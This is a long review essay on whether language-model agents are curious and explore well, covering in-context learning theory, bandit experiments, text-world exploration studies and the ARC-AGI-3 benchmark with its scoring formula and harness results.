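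Reflexion, whose agents write down lessons from failed attempts, and Voyager, which builds up a library of reusable code, both keep what they learn. But neither has a part that predicts how the environment will respond and checks the prediction, so they can't choose actions in order to learn from them. The AI Scientist, AlphaEvolve, FunSearch and CORAL have all produced impressive research, but they fail the fifth condition because people supplied the problem or the score to maximise. This failure counts much less against them, because they could still be curious about the problems people give them.

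A few research systems do better. WorldLLM keeps hypotheses in ordinary language about how its environment works, revises them based on what happens, and uses its prediction errors to choose actions. According to its paper, it meets all of the first four conditions, although its weights never change. SENSEI trains a model of its environment and seeks out situations where that model is uncertain. AutoDiscovery records a language model's confidence in a hypothesis before and after a test on real data, and concentrates its search where that confidence changes most. It comes closest to meeting the fifth condition because it chooses its own questions, but people still supply the datasets.

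Even by this standard, at least one agent built on a language model is curious, though the agents most people use may not be. Amayuelas and colleagues judge the failing systems by their published designs, which show whether a system has a separate part for making and checking predictions. A large model might make and check predictions inside its network, where this would be much harder to see. In such cases they conclude only that curiosity "has not been demonstrated". This exception could cover the models behind Claude and ChatGPT.

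The paper proposes behavioural tests for hidden computation. Testers could check whether a set of observations improves an agent's predictions, compared with those of an agent that never made the observations. They could also offer the agent two actions that are equally useful for its task and see whether it prefers the more informative one. The paper reports no results from either test. The second would be hard to complete because testers must also check that the preference disappears when they switch off whatever produces it, and nobody knows where to find that in a large network.

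One reply is that agents with tools already interact with the world, but the paper argues that an agent can run commands all day without getting better at predicting their results. This is a fair point, but the paper supports it with a study by Engländer and colleagues that measured whether agents used what they found, not whether their predictions improved. Another reply is that reinforcement learning changes the weights. Developers normally finish that training before release, so it can't help an agent respond to what it saw a minute ago.

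### Learning inside the context window

In-context learning is the most serious reply because it happens while the agent works. Amayuelas and colleagues grant that it could satisfy the first two conditions, since a model's predictions can improve as observations build up in its context. But they argue that in-context learning alone does not make an agent choose informative actions or retain the improvement.

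A mathematical result makes the distinction between a changed context and changed weights look less important. A language model's network is a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer draws on the context, and another layer multiplies the result by its weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that a block with a context gives exactly the same output as a block without one whose weights have changed by

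ΔW = (W · δA) · Aᵀ / ‖A‖²

W stands for the weights, A is what the attention layer passes on without the context, and δA is the change in A when the context is added. Aᵀ is A written as a row, and ‖A‖² is the sum of the squares of its entries. For an example with single numbers instead of lists, suppose W is 2 and the attention layer passes on 3 without the context and 4.5 with it. The output with the context is 2 × 4.5 = 9. To get the same output without the context, the weight would have to be 3 instead of 2. The formula gives this increase of 1, since (2 × 1.5) × 3 / 9 = 1. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to any token and any block in a more realistic network.

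This equivalence doesn't prove that the model is learning. The computer never calculates or stores the altered weights, and the equivalence holds for any prompt, including one with nothing to learn, and even for an untrained network. Dherin and colleagues showed that in one simplified case the context has the same effect as a step of ordinary training, but whether a real model's predictions improve has to be tested by experiment.

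Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, used in-context learning to drive exploration. They trained a small network to predict what would happen in many simulated environments, then froze it and trained a second network, the explorer, to choose actions. They rewarded the explorer for observations that improved the frozen network's predictions of later events. To measure the improvement, they compared the predictions made with the observation in context and with it masked.

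They proved that no practical reward of this kind can measure information gain without bias in every environment. The problem arises when each situation depends on the one before. Knowing where a ball is now helps predict where it will be next, even for someone who already knows the laws of motion. The reward would therefore count the ball's position as informative, even though the predictor learned nothing from it about how the environment works. Over long runs, the bias shrinks to zero if each action's result is independent of the earlier ones, as in a series of separate experiments.

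Three tests of this easier kind gave good results. The explorers had to map an unknown function, break codes in Mastermind, and work out what potions do to stones in the game Alchemy. In one version of Mastermind, the program scrambled some of the explorer's guesses before scoring them, which made the feedback unreliable. An explorer rewarded for surprise did worse there than random guessing, but explorers rewarded for improved prediction still did well.

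After training, the explorer chose informative actions in new environments, using only the history it was given. Fixed weights therefore do not rule out acting to learn. But these were small networks built for the purpose, and the explorer sought information because the researchers rewarded it for doing so. The experiment doesn't establish that a general language model does the same. Elmoznino and colleagues also note that large models' probabilities are often poorly calibrated, and that the gains from in-context learning shrink as the context grows.

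### Questions in conversation

The evidence about general models comes from their behaviour, starting with the questions they ask. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) tests whether models can ask good questions by giving them logic problems with missing facts and letting them request those facts. The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, almost always noticed that something was missing, but they underestimated how much. When two facts were missing, no model asked for exactly the right ones more than 40% of the time, and with three missing the best rate was below 20%. The models solved the problems when they had all the facts, so the results are evidence that their ability to ask good questions is limited but not absent.

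*What Makes a Question Curious?* examines the questions chatbots ask users unprompted, using four public collections of conversations. GPT-5-mini sorted the questions into types. Questions about the user's assumptions, the causes of something or other possible explanations counted as curious, but "Would you like me to continue?" did not. Human annotators agreed with 92% of the model's judgements about which questions were curious.

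| Collection | Genuine questions to the user | Curious questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 50,989 | 19,755 | 39% |
| ShareGPT | 21,462 | 6,190 | 29% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 159,918 | 33,938 | 21% |
| OASST1 | 3,116 | 876 | 28% |

The paper's summary gives a lower range, 17% to 28%. Its detailed percentages are lower than the table's because they are shares of everything that looked like a question, including dialogue in stories the chatbot wrote.

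People wrote the assistant's replies in OASST1, so the last row can serve as a human control group. These writers' share of curious questions falls in the middle of the chatbots' range. The comparison is rough because the collections covered different topics, but it suggests that a low share may have as much to do with the role of assistant as with being a language model.

The chatbots in these collections are old, and the paper acknowledges that it may miss recent changes in newer models. Excluding unclear or intrusive questions, GPT-4 had the highest rate, at 54%, compared with 48% for Claude 2 and 20% for the smallest Llama 2 model. This isn't a fair ranking, because the models had different users and topics.

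It does include a small trial with GPT-5-mini, on 80 messages where a curious question might have been useful. The model asked such a question in 1.2% of its replies when told to answer directly, 52.5% when told to ask questions if needed, and 83.8% when encouraged to be curious. The model was able to ask these questions, and whether it did depended largely on a sentence of instruction. Every condition included an instruction about questions, so the trial doesn't show what the model would have done by default.

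Developers may also have trained some of this behaviour out. In a survey of 50 people for the same paper, participants most often preferred a direct answer over either kind of question, although they more often picked the curious question as the one that would make them want to continue. If the people who rate answers during training have similar preferences, they will teach models to answer rather than ask questions.

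### What agents do without a push

A chatbot may ask few questions out of politeness rather than a lack of curiosity. Agents working alone have less reason to hold back, and Engländer and colleagues measured how much prompting one needed before it used an answer it had come across. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used a planted file containing the answer in 23% of runs with a plain prompt and 37% when the prompt told it to investigate every file. The rate rose to 53% when it was asked, at the moment of discovery, whether anything it had seen might be relevant, and to 95% when it was told to run the file.

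More reasoning also helped, raising the rate from 11% at the lowest setting to 37% at the highest. A more obvious file name did not help on SWE-Bench, where the researchers labelled the file as the solution to the specific task and as something to read first, but the agent used it in 7% of runs. Giving agents an extra tool for editing files made them less likely to investigate, perhaps because they went straight to the editing they had learned in training.

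All this suggests that those models from 2025 were only weakly disposed to investigate, and that this hurt their performance. The prompt that made the agent most likely to investigate also gave its best results on the ordinary version of Terminal-Bench, 44.5% against 40% with the plain prompt. This modestly supports the idea behind premise 2, that curiosity helps with other things.

The results differ when models have no task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three times each. The agents had a memory, could write to a human operator and were told in the prompt that they could do what they wanted. In seven of the 18 runs, they took up projects. One agent built on OpenAI's o3 reviewed what it knew about how ants find food, invented an algorithm with "negative pheromones" that mark bad routes, and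 found four bugs in its own code. In four runs the agents experimented on themselves, and in the other seven they mostly philosophised about their own nature.

This looks more like curiosity than anything the coding agents did. However, the prompt also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so the exploration was prompted. The agents had little to investigate besides themselves, which may explain some of the philosophy. The experiment shows that those models could find something to investigate when told to, but not whether they would do so in the middle of other work.

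### Stated motivation

Asking models about tasks might reveal differences in how keenly they take them up. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate their motivation for more than 1,300 small tasks on a scale from 0 to 100. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all now well behind the leading ones. They tended to give coding tasks high ratings and gave counting from one to a billion a low one. The ratings were consistent, with an average correlation of 0.88 between a model's first and second answers.

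The ratings were also somewhat related to behaviour. Another language model scored the finished work, and its effort scores had a correlation of 0.31 to 0.44 with stated motivation, depending on how and when the researchers asked about motivation. The correlation was 0.33 to 0.41 for overall quality and 0.18 to 0.30 for answer length. A correlation of 0.4 means that motivation ratings account for about 16% of the variation in the scores. In a separate experiment, the researchers had each model choose between pairs of tasks. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task an average of 12 points higher than the other.

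Nahum and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they have motivation, but much of the data could also be explained by the text the models have read. The type of task accounts for 68% of the variation in the ratings, and a model that has read what people think of tedious work could predict both the rating and the half-hearted effort. The researchers also tried to change motivation directly by adding a sentence before the task. Telling a model that its effort would make no difference reduced both its rating and its effort, but the sentence ended by saying there was "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction. Sentences meant to motivate the models reliably raised their ratings but only sometimes improved their performance.

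So these models' stated motivation helps somewhat in predicting what they will do. It is indirect evidence about curiosity, because a model can rate a task highly for being useful or easy. The researchers asked about interest separately and found that it correlated with challenge and value, but they did not test whether models that reported more interest looked for more information.

### Reports of interest

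The experiments on asking and exploring don't test whether models feel anything when they explore. The obvious evidence would be models' descriptions of themselves, and the agents in Szeider's experiment produced many. One agent built on Gemini wrongly predicted its own next action and called the result an "exciting discovery".

A language model can easily say it is curious without the behaviour that normally goes with it. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) counts a reply as curious only if it contains a real question. Its example of a reply that fails opens with interest in the customs around Brazilian football ("I'm intrigued"), then describes them without asking a question.

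Models' ratings of their own motivation give another reason for doubt. Models gave high ratings for their motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which they cannot do. Survey respondents expected a typical person to be keen to volunteer, but not an AI system. The models' answers matched what a person might say, as one would expect of systems trained on human writing.

Models can also be wrong about what is going on inside them. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted a concept in a model's internal activity and asked the model to name it. A Llama model often made up an answer, and "apple" accounted for 21% of its wrong guesses. If a model can't reliably name a concept in its own network, its reports about something as subtle as interest are weak evidence.

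None of this rules out that models have feelings. Nahum and colleagues make no claim either way, and Szeider thinks the patterns probably come from training data rather than self-awareness. A model's denials are no better evidence than its enthusiasm, because developers can train a model to deny having feelings whether or not it has any.

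## Exploring when the best choice is unknown

Exploration can help even an agent whose only aim is reward, because it may not know which action yields the most. The simplest version of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machines once called one-armed bandits. An agent repeatedly chooses among several options, each with an unknown average reward, and sees only the reward from the option it chose. It has to divide its turns between exploiting the option that has done best so far and exploring the others, which may be better.

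Researchers score an agent by its regret, the reward it loses by not always choosing the best option:

R_T = T · μ* − E[ μ_{a_1} + … + μ_{a_T} ]

T is the number of turns, μ* is the average payoff of the best option, μ_{a_t} is the average payoff of the option chosen on turn t, and E denotes the average over chance. If the best option has an average payoff of 0.8 and an agent always chooses one with an average payoff of 0.6, the agent's regret grows by 0.2 per turn and reaches 200 after 1,000 turns.

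### The upper-confidence-bound rule

Suppose option A has averaged 0.6 over 10 tries and option B has averaged 0.5 over 2. A greedy chooser will keep picking A unless A's average drops below 0.5. But two tries are poor evidence. If each try pays either 1 or nothing, an option with an 80% chance of paying on each try has a 32% chance of paying exactly once in two tries, so B could easily be the better option. The greedy chooser won't find out, because it can learn about B only by choosing it.

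The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's average and picks the option with the highest total:

score(a) = average(a) + √(2 ln t / n(a))

Here t is the number of tries so far, and n(a) is the number of those tries that used option a. After 12 tries, ln t is about 2.485.

| Option | Average | Tries | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | √(4.97 / 10) ≈ 0.70 | 1.30 |
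| B | 0.5 | 2 | √(4.97 / 2) ≈ 1.58 | 2.08 |

The rule picks B. If B kept averaging 0.5, the rule would choose it six times in a row before returning to A. An option's bonus shrinks each time the agent tries it and grows slowly while the agent doesn't, so no option is ever dropped for good. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) explains that UCB's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of turns, and that no method can beat logarithmic growth in the long run. The logarithm only doubles when the number of turns rises from a thousand to a million.

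UCB explores only for the sake of later reward, so bandits test whether an agent can learn from exploration, not whether it is curious.

### The first tests on language models

The finding that language models explore too little goes back to *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* by Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024). They described five buttons to a model and put the results of its earlier presses in its context window. One button paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. In more than 60% of runs with a plain prompt and 500 rounds, GPT-4 stopped pressing the best button early and never returned to it. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse.

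The only arrangement that worked was GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted at the need to explore, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and listed each button's number of presses and average payoff. In 40 runs of 200 rounds, it ignored the best button for the whole second half in 3% of runs. This rose to 12% when the prompt gave the raw history instead of the averages. Raising the temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, did not solve the problem. GPT-4 still abandoned the best button in four runs out of ten, compared with five out of ten at the lower temperature. When asked for a probability for each button instead of a choice, the model also failed, because it spread its presses almost evenly to the end and never used what it had learned.

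Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found a similar pattern in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. Given ten buttons and 50 presses, the largest model tried only 65% of the buttons on average, and hardly any new ones after the first ten presses. With 20 buttons, it tried 45%. The 45% figure is weaker evidence of poor exploration than it seems, since trying all 20 buttons would use 40% of the presses, and the larger models had lower regret than UCB over such a short run.

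The researchers then asked the largest model to write out the UCB rule, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations gave the right button 87% of the time. In those cases it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried. But when the set-up had the model try every button at the start, its regret came close to UCB's, so it could use the evidence once it had it.

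These results come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Gemma 2, which were all superseded long ago, so the figures don't describe what current models do.

### Instructions and the pull of words

A small change of wording can make a model explore more. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, compared two prompts. One told the model to maximise its reward by pulling the arm with the highest chance of success, and the other told it to do so by "finding out" which arm that was. With the first prompt, models often settled early on a poor arm. With the second, GPT-4 had the lowest regret of the four models tested, all since superseded, and roughly matched the classical methods on two arms whose chances of success differed by at least 0.4. It struggled when the difference was 0.2, so the instruction got it to explore but did not make it good at telling similar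 arms apart.

Words can also suppress exploration. In *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026), a model chose among three options that always paid exactly 75, 50 and 25, so trying each one once was enough to find the best. The researchers changed only the options' names. The table gives regret for a version about recommending clothes, on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst). The ranking names were "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest".

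| Chooser | Ranking names, accurate | Random strings | Ranking names, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| UCB, which ignores names | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With the names reversed, OLMo chose the worst option on every turn. Trusting a label can be reasonable, since accurate names allowed two of the models to beat UCB, which has to try every option. The mistake was failing to check the label, which would have taken two turns. The ranking names mostly did not mislead Gemini, but its regret rose to 0.56 when misleading names drew on ordinary knowledge about clothes.

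The models also explored much more when the payoffs were −25, −50 and −75 than when each was 100 higher, apparently because a negative number looks like a bad result and a positive one looks good enough. Adding or subtracting 100 from every payoff doesn't change which option is best, and UCB would make the same choices in both cases. A warning about misleading names, together with the sentence "Make sure to explore", made the models try more options, which usually lowered regret when the names were misleading and raised it when they were accurate. Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times and used fairly small models, so the strongest systems may be less easily misled.

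### Better scores from greedier play

Training on bandits reliably improves a model's scores, but higher scores don't always come from better exploration. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained small Qwen 2.5 models in several ways. One method had a model imitate worked UCB calculations, and another used reinforcement learning to reward it for matching UCB's choices. The table shows results for the larger model, with 7 billion weights, on bandits with five options and 300 rounds. The last column is the share of runs in which the agent never chose the best option in the second half.

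| Agent | Average reward | Best option chosen | Best option abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 1.01 | 71.7% | 25.0% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| Model before training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0% |
| Model trained on UCB's calculations | 1.05 | 81.3% | 6.2% |
| Model rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 9.4% |

The untrained model never abandoned the best option, but it wasted many turns on bad ones. The model rewarded for matching UCB chose the best option more often than UCB did, but it also abandoned that option more often, in six runs against UCB's three. With only 64 runs, this second difference could be chance, but the model's written reasoning suggests why it might be real. The model used a bonus of C · √(ln(n + 1) / n), where n is the number of tries of that option and C is a constant. This formula omits the total number of tries, t, which UCB's bonus includes.

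In the earlier example, with C at the researchers' value of 0.5, the altered bonus for option B stays at 0.37 however long the agent ignores B. The version of UCB used as the teacher would raise the bonus from 0.56 after 12 total tries to 0.93 after 1,000. The altered rule can therefore permanently abandon an option after a little bad luck. The reward did little to discourage this because UCB itself mostly picks the option with the best average late in a run, so a greedy model matches it most of the time.

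Whether this is a flaw depends on the use. The higher average would be worth having when choosing advertisements for a website, but permanently discarding the best drug in one run out of eleven would be a problem for a laboratory. Average reward over a few hundred turns does not show whether an agent explores well or commits early and is usually lucky.

### Comparison with people

Reasoning before answering can make language models explore more like people. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found that it raised directed exploration, the deliberate choice of uncertain options, to human levels when payoffs stayed fixed, but models still fell short when payoffs changed over time. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) found that most models did worse than people at Little Alchemy 2, a game where players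 combine elements to discover new ones. The exception was o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separated gathering evidence from drawing conclusions. One of four buttons lit up red 90% of the time and the other three 50% of the time. A player pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, earning nothing for the presses, and then had to identify the 90% button. Some buttons were blocked in each round.

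A perfect player would succeed in 67.8% of games. The 46 people who finished all 100 of their games averaged about 61%, and the best models, such as GPT-5 mini, roughly equalled them. To separate poor conclusions from poorly chosen presses, the researchers calculated how often players would have succeeded had they drawn the best possible conclusion from their presses. Any remaining shortfall from perfect play must come from the choice of presses. Longer reasoning cut the models' losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, but losses from poorly chosen presses by only 3.0. Several models drew conclusions at least as well as people did, but every model was worse than people at choosing presses.

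Reward-seeking can't explain this result, because the task offered no reward. The best strategy was to keep pressing the most likely button, and people followed it more closely than the models did, especially when that button was blocked and they had to choose the next most likely one. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 chose which buttons to press almost independently of the evidence. So the models not only tend to stop exploring too soon but are also worse than people at choosing what to test.

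### Exploring text worlds

Bandits leave out most of what exploring involves in ordinary life, such as finding out which rooms, objects and actions exist. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, used three text worlds that include these. ALFWorld simulates a household, ScienceWorld a place for simple experiments, and TextCraft a crafting game with hidden recipes. For each world the researchers listed checkpoints, facts that a competent explorer should discover, such as a reachable place, an important object or an action that works. Their measure is the share of checkpoints an agent reaches:

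coverage = checkpoints discovered / all checkpoints

They gave each agent up to 100 steps and no task except to gather as much useful information as possible. To test whether the discoveries were useful, they gave a summary of them to a small model, Qwen3-4B, which then attempted tasks in the same world.

| Explorer | Average coverage | Change in the small model's success, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
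| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after training on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |

Claude Opus 4.5 explored thoroughly, using most of its steps, whereas GPT-4.1 often stopped after a third of them. Stronger models have since superseded both. The poor explorers' notes did slight harm, probably because an incomplete account of a place can mislead. The agents were told to explore, so the experiment measures ability and doesn't show whether Claude would have explored as carefully while pursuing another goal.

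Ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks made the small model Qwen3-4B much better at those tasks but worse at exploring. Ye and colleagues therefore devoted about one practice run in six to exploration, with coverage as the reward. The model's success rate was 73.9% with task training alone and 77.2% with the mixed training. Exploring before receiving its task raised the success rate of the model with mixed training to 79.5%, but didn't help the model trained only on tasks.

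The mixed training also changed how agents behaved when they failed. Agents trained only on tasks repeated the same action in 63.4% of cases and never recovered from an error, while agents with the mixed training repeated themselves in 24.9% of cases and recovered in 20.1%. This is some of the better evidence that exploration helps with other things, as the causal reading of premise 2 requires. The gain was only a few points, though, and the reward depended on a list of checkpoints that somebody who already knew the world had written. A truly unfamiliar place has no such list. (The games in ARC-AGI-3 withhold even the goal.)

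### Newer models

Two papers from October 2026 tested more recent systems. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) gave models a limited number of noisy measurements to find the best of many options, and divided their shortfall into losses from exploration and from the final selection. For GPT-6.1 Sol, released in September, the exploration loss was 0.93 and the selection loss was 0.16. Exploration was also the larger loss for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the researchers ran these models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and the prompt did not mention measurement error, so the results probably understate what the models can do.

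*AdaExploreBench* (2026) tests whether agents notice and adapt to changes in their surroundings. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored below 70%. It used fewer probes than GPT-6 Sol, which scored lower, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used the most probes and scored lower than both. The number of probes is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent explores.

### A missing ability or a trained habit

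Models might explore badly because they lack an ability, such as tracking how uncertain each option is or working out which test would be most informative. Or they might have acquired a habit of acting at once, because developers train them to give correct answers quickly. If they lack an ability, instructions should do little, and failures should persist even when there is no reward to draw the model away from exploring and get worse as the evidence gets noisier. If the cause is a habit, an instruction or a small change in the reward should increase exploration considerably, and further training on tasks alone should reduce it.

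Much of the evidence is consistent with models exploring too little out of habit. Telling GPT-4 to find out which option was best helped it, and task training lowered coverage in the text worlds. Schmied and colleagues found that a one-point bonus for each new button a model tried during training raised the share of buttons it tried from 50% to 70%. *Clearing the Fog* (2026) identifies expert demonstrations as a likely source of the habit. Exploratory actions, such as looking at the next page of results in an online shop, made up only 0.10% of the demonstrations it examined, presumably because experts already know where to go. Reinforcement learning did not correct this afterwards, since a model that almost never explores is rarely rewarded for exploring.

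*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) also points to premature commitment. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, had 48 queries to find the highest value in a branching tree where some branches start well and then level off. It reached 63% of the maximum on average. When the researchers divided the 48 queries among four separate runs and kept the best result, it reached 94%. A single run could have made the same queries, so the model lost out by staying on the first branch that looked promising. On the study's other two tasks, splitting the queries made little difference to GPT-5's results. A program of a few lines that mixed random exploration with exploitation beat GPT-5 on all three tasks.

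The comparison with people is the best evidence that models lack an ability needed to explore well. The models in that study were told that their only job was to gather evidence and had no reward to pursue instead, yet they still chose worse tests than people after long reasoning. GPT-4's trouble with options that differed by 0.2 also fits this explanation. Habit seems to explain much of why models explore so little, while limited ability seems to explain much of why they choose poorly what to explore when the evidence is noisy or the world changes.

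The two can be hard to tell apart, because a model that has almost stopped exploring gets little practice at doing it well. But they affect premise 3 differently. Developers can change a habit by rewarding exploration, as *Look Before You Leap* did with a small share of the training. Nobody has yet shown that the same method makes models as good as people at choosing what to test.

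## Games without instructions: the ARC-AGI-3 test

In a bandit experiment, the player knows what the buttons are and that the aim is to find the best one. The games in ARC-AGI-3 come with no stated rules or aim, so the player has to work out both by acting. That makes them the most direct test yet of whether AI can learn from exploration. The best models scored under 1% in March 2026. By November one model had scored 100%, but people disagree about how much of that score was due to the model itself.

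### How the games work

The ARC Prize Foundation set up its own game studio to make the test. Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn, a player can press one of a few keys, select a cell or, in some games, undo the last move. Nothing changes while the player is thinking, so quick reflexes don't help.

The rules are simple once a player knows them. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the rules of a game called BP35. Pressing left moves the player one cell left if that cell is clear. When gravity points upwards, the player rises if the cell above is clear. Clicking a green support removes it. Nobody tells the player these rules, or even that the game has gravity.

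A game has at least six levels. The first level is easy enough that random play sometimes wins it, and later levels combine rules that the player met earlier. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers assumed only what very young children know about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals. They used no letters, numbers or pictures of real things, and no conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make the games different from one another and from existing video games. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

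The foundation says the games test four abilities:

- exploration, which is getting information by acting;
- modelling, which is turning observations into an account that predicts what will happen next;
- goal-setting, which is working out what to aim for without being told;
- planning and execution, which includes changing course when something unexpected happens.

Anyone can play 25 of the games online. The foundation keeps another 110 hidden so that models can't train on them, 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for its annual competition. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on an older ARC puzzle, the model's reasoning used the puzzles' standard numbering of colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC data in training. The foundation therefore made the hidden games harder than the public ones and different from them.

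Liew thinks the public games don't test exploration at all. *Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) reports that trivial strategies can beat all 25, ten of them with a single blind action. This seems to conflict with the foundation's checks, in which random players took up to a million steps without beating any level after the first. Liew also found a software flaw that lets players bypass 18 of the games, so at least some of these wins probably come from bugs. But Liew and the foundation agree that only the hidden games are a real test.

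### The human trials

The foundation tried out 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Participants received no instructions about how to solve the games. They were paid $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people attempted each game, and the foundation considered it for the test only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter. Successful attempts took a median of about eight minutes.

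The foundation's frequent statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is true in the sense that each game was solved by some people, but a typical person would not solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but the figure is plausible because a game could qualify for the test even if only two in ten people finished it.

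### The scoring formula

An agent's score on a level depends on how many actions it took compared with people:

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the human baseline. To set the baseline, the foundation ranks the people who completed the level by how few actions they used and takes the one in the middle (the slower of the middle two if the number is even). Suppose the baseline is 20 actions. An agent that takes 40 gets (20/40)² = 0.25, a quarter of the credit. One that takes 100 gets 0.04, and the foundation stops the run at about that point, because it allows an agent only five times the human number. An agent that takes 10 has a ratio of 2, which the formula cuts to 1.15 before squaring, so the level is worth 1.32. (The paper's text gives the maximum as 115%, which doesn't match its printed formula.)

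Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, level l has a weight of l, and the score for the game is

E = min( Σ_{l ≤ k} l / Σ_{l ≤ n} l , Σ_{l ≤ k} l · S_l / Σ_{l ≤ n} l )

where k is the number of levels the agent completed. The first term is a cap. It prevents an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the easy ones. The total score is the average over all games.

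Take a game with five levels, whose weights add up to 15, and an agent that matches the human baseline except on one level.

| What happens on the odd level | Calculation | Score for the game |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the human actions on level 1 | (0.25 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 15 | 95% |
| Twice the human actions on level 5 | (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 1.25) / 15 | 75% |
| Level 5 never completed | (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 15 | 67% |

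Two agents can therefore get the same score in different ways. A score of 50% could come from an agent that finishes everything with 41% more actions than people need, or from one that plays as efficiently as people but gets stuck halfway.

The formula also lowers the score for every action an agent takes to find something out, so the agent has to explore in few actions as well as successfully. Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence had no penalty for wasted actions. A model loses no points for reasoning between actions, however long it takes, or for running tools behind the scenes.

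### From under 1% to 100%

When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, the best of four leading models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok-4.20 0.10%. Much simpler programs had done better in a preview competition the year before, though on different games. The winner, a small neural network, scored 12.58%. It learned to predict which actions would change the picture, then tried as many of those as it could to find a winning combination.

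By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, up from 0.4% for GPT-5.5. The score still seemed puzzlingly low to OpenAI, because Sol had solved an old problem in graph theory and finished *Pokémon FireRed*. Its researchers looked at the game logs and blamed the foundation's harness, the software that connected the model to the games. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights that had led to them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

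OpenAI changed two settings so that Sol kept its reasoning from turn to turn and summarised its history when it grew too long, instead of losing the beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. I find OpenAI's explanation convincing, even though it suits the company, because anyone who kept forgetting why they had tried each thing would probably struggle to learn much by exploring.

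In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on the public games using the company's AVO software. The model scored about 30% without it. NVIDIA originally built AVO to speed up programs that run on its chips. The software gives a model lasting memory, tools for writing and testing code, and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. For the games, NVIDIA changed the tools and the scoring but kept the underlying agent.

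A perfect score on the public games proves little by itself. The foundation has released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves, and it keeps public scores off its official leaderboard. But the jump from 30% still needs explaining, and a similar system better shows what such software adds. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write the rules of each game as a computer program. Their harness checks the program against every move so far and reports any wrong predictions. The model can also search for a plan inside the program without using moves in the real game. When the model carries out the plan, the harness stops it as soon as the game's response differs from the program's prediction.

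This raised Claude Fable 5's score on the public games from 58.7%, with its usual coding software, to 99.2%. Zeng and colleagues then removed parts of the system and ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games that take people the most actions.

| Version of the harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No checking against past moves | 62.3% |
| No searching for plans inside the program | 59.2% |
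| Rules written in ordinary prose | 58.8% |
| No stopping at surprises | 52.4% |

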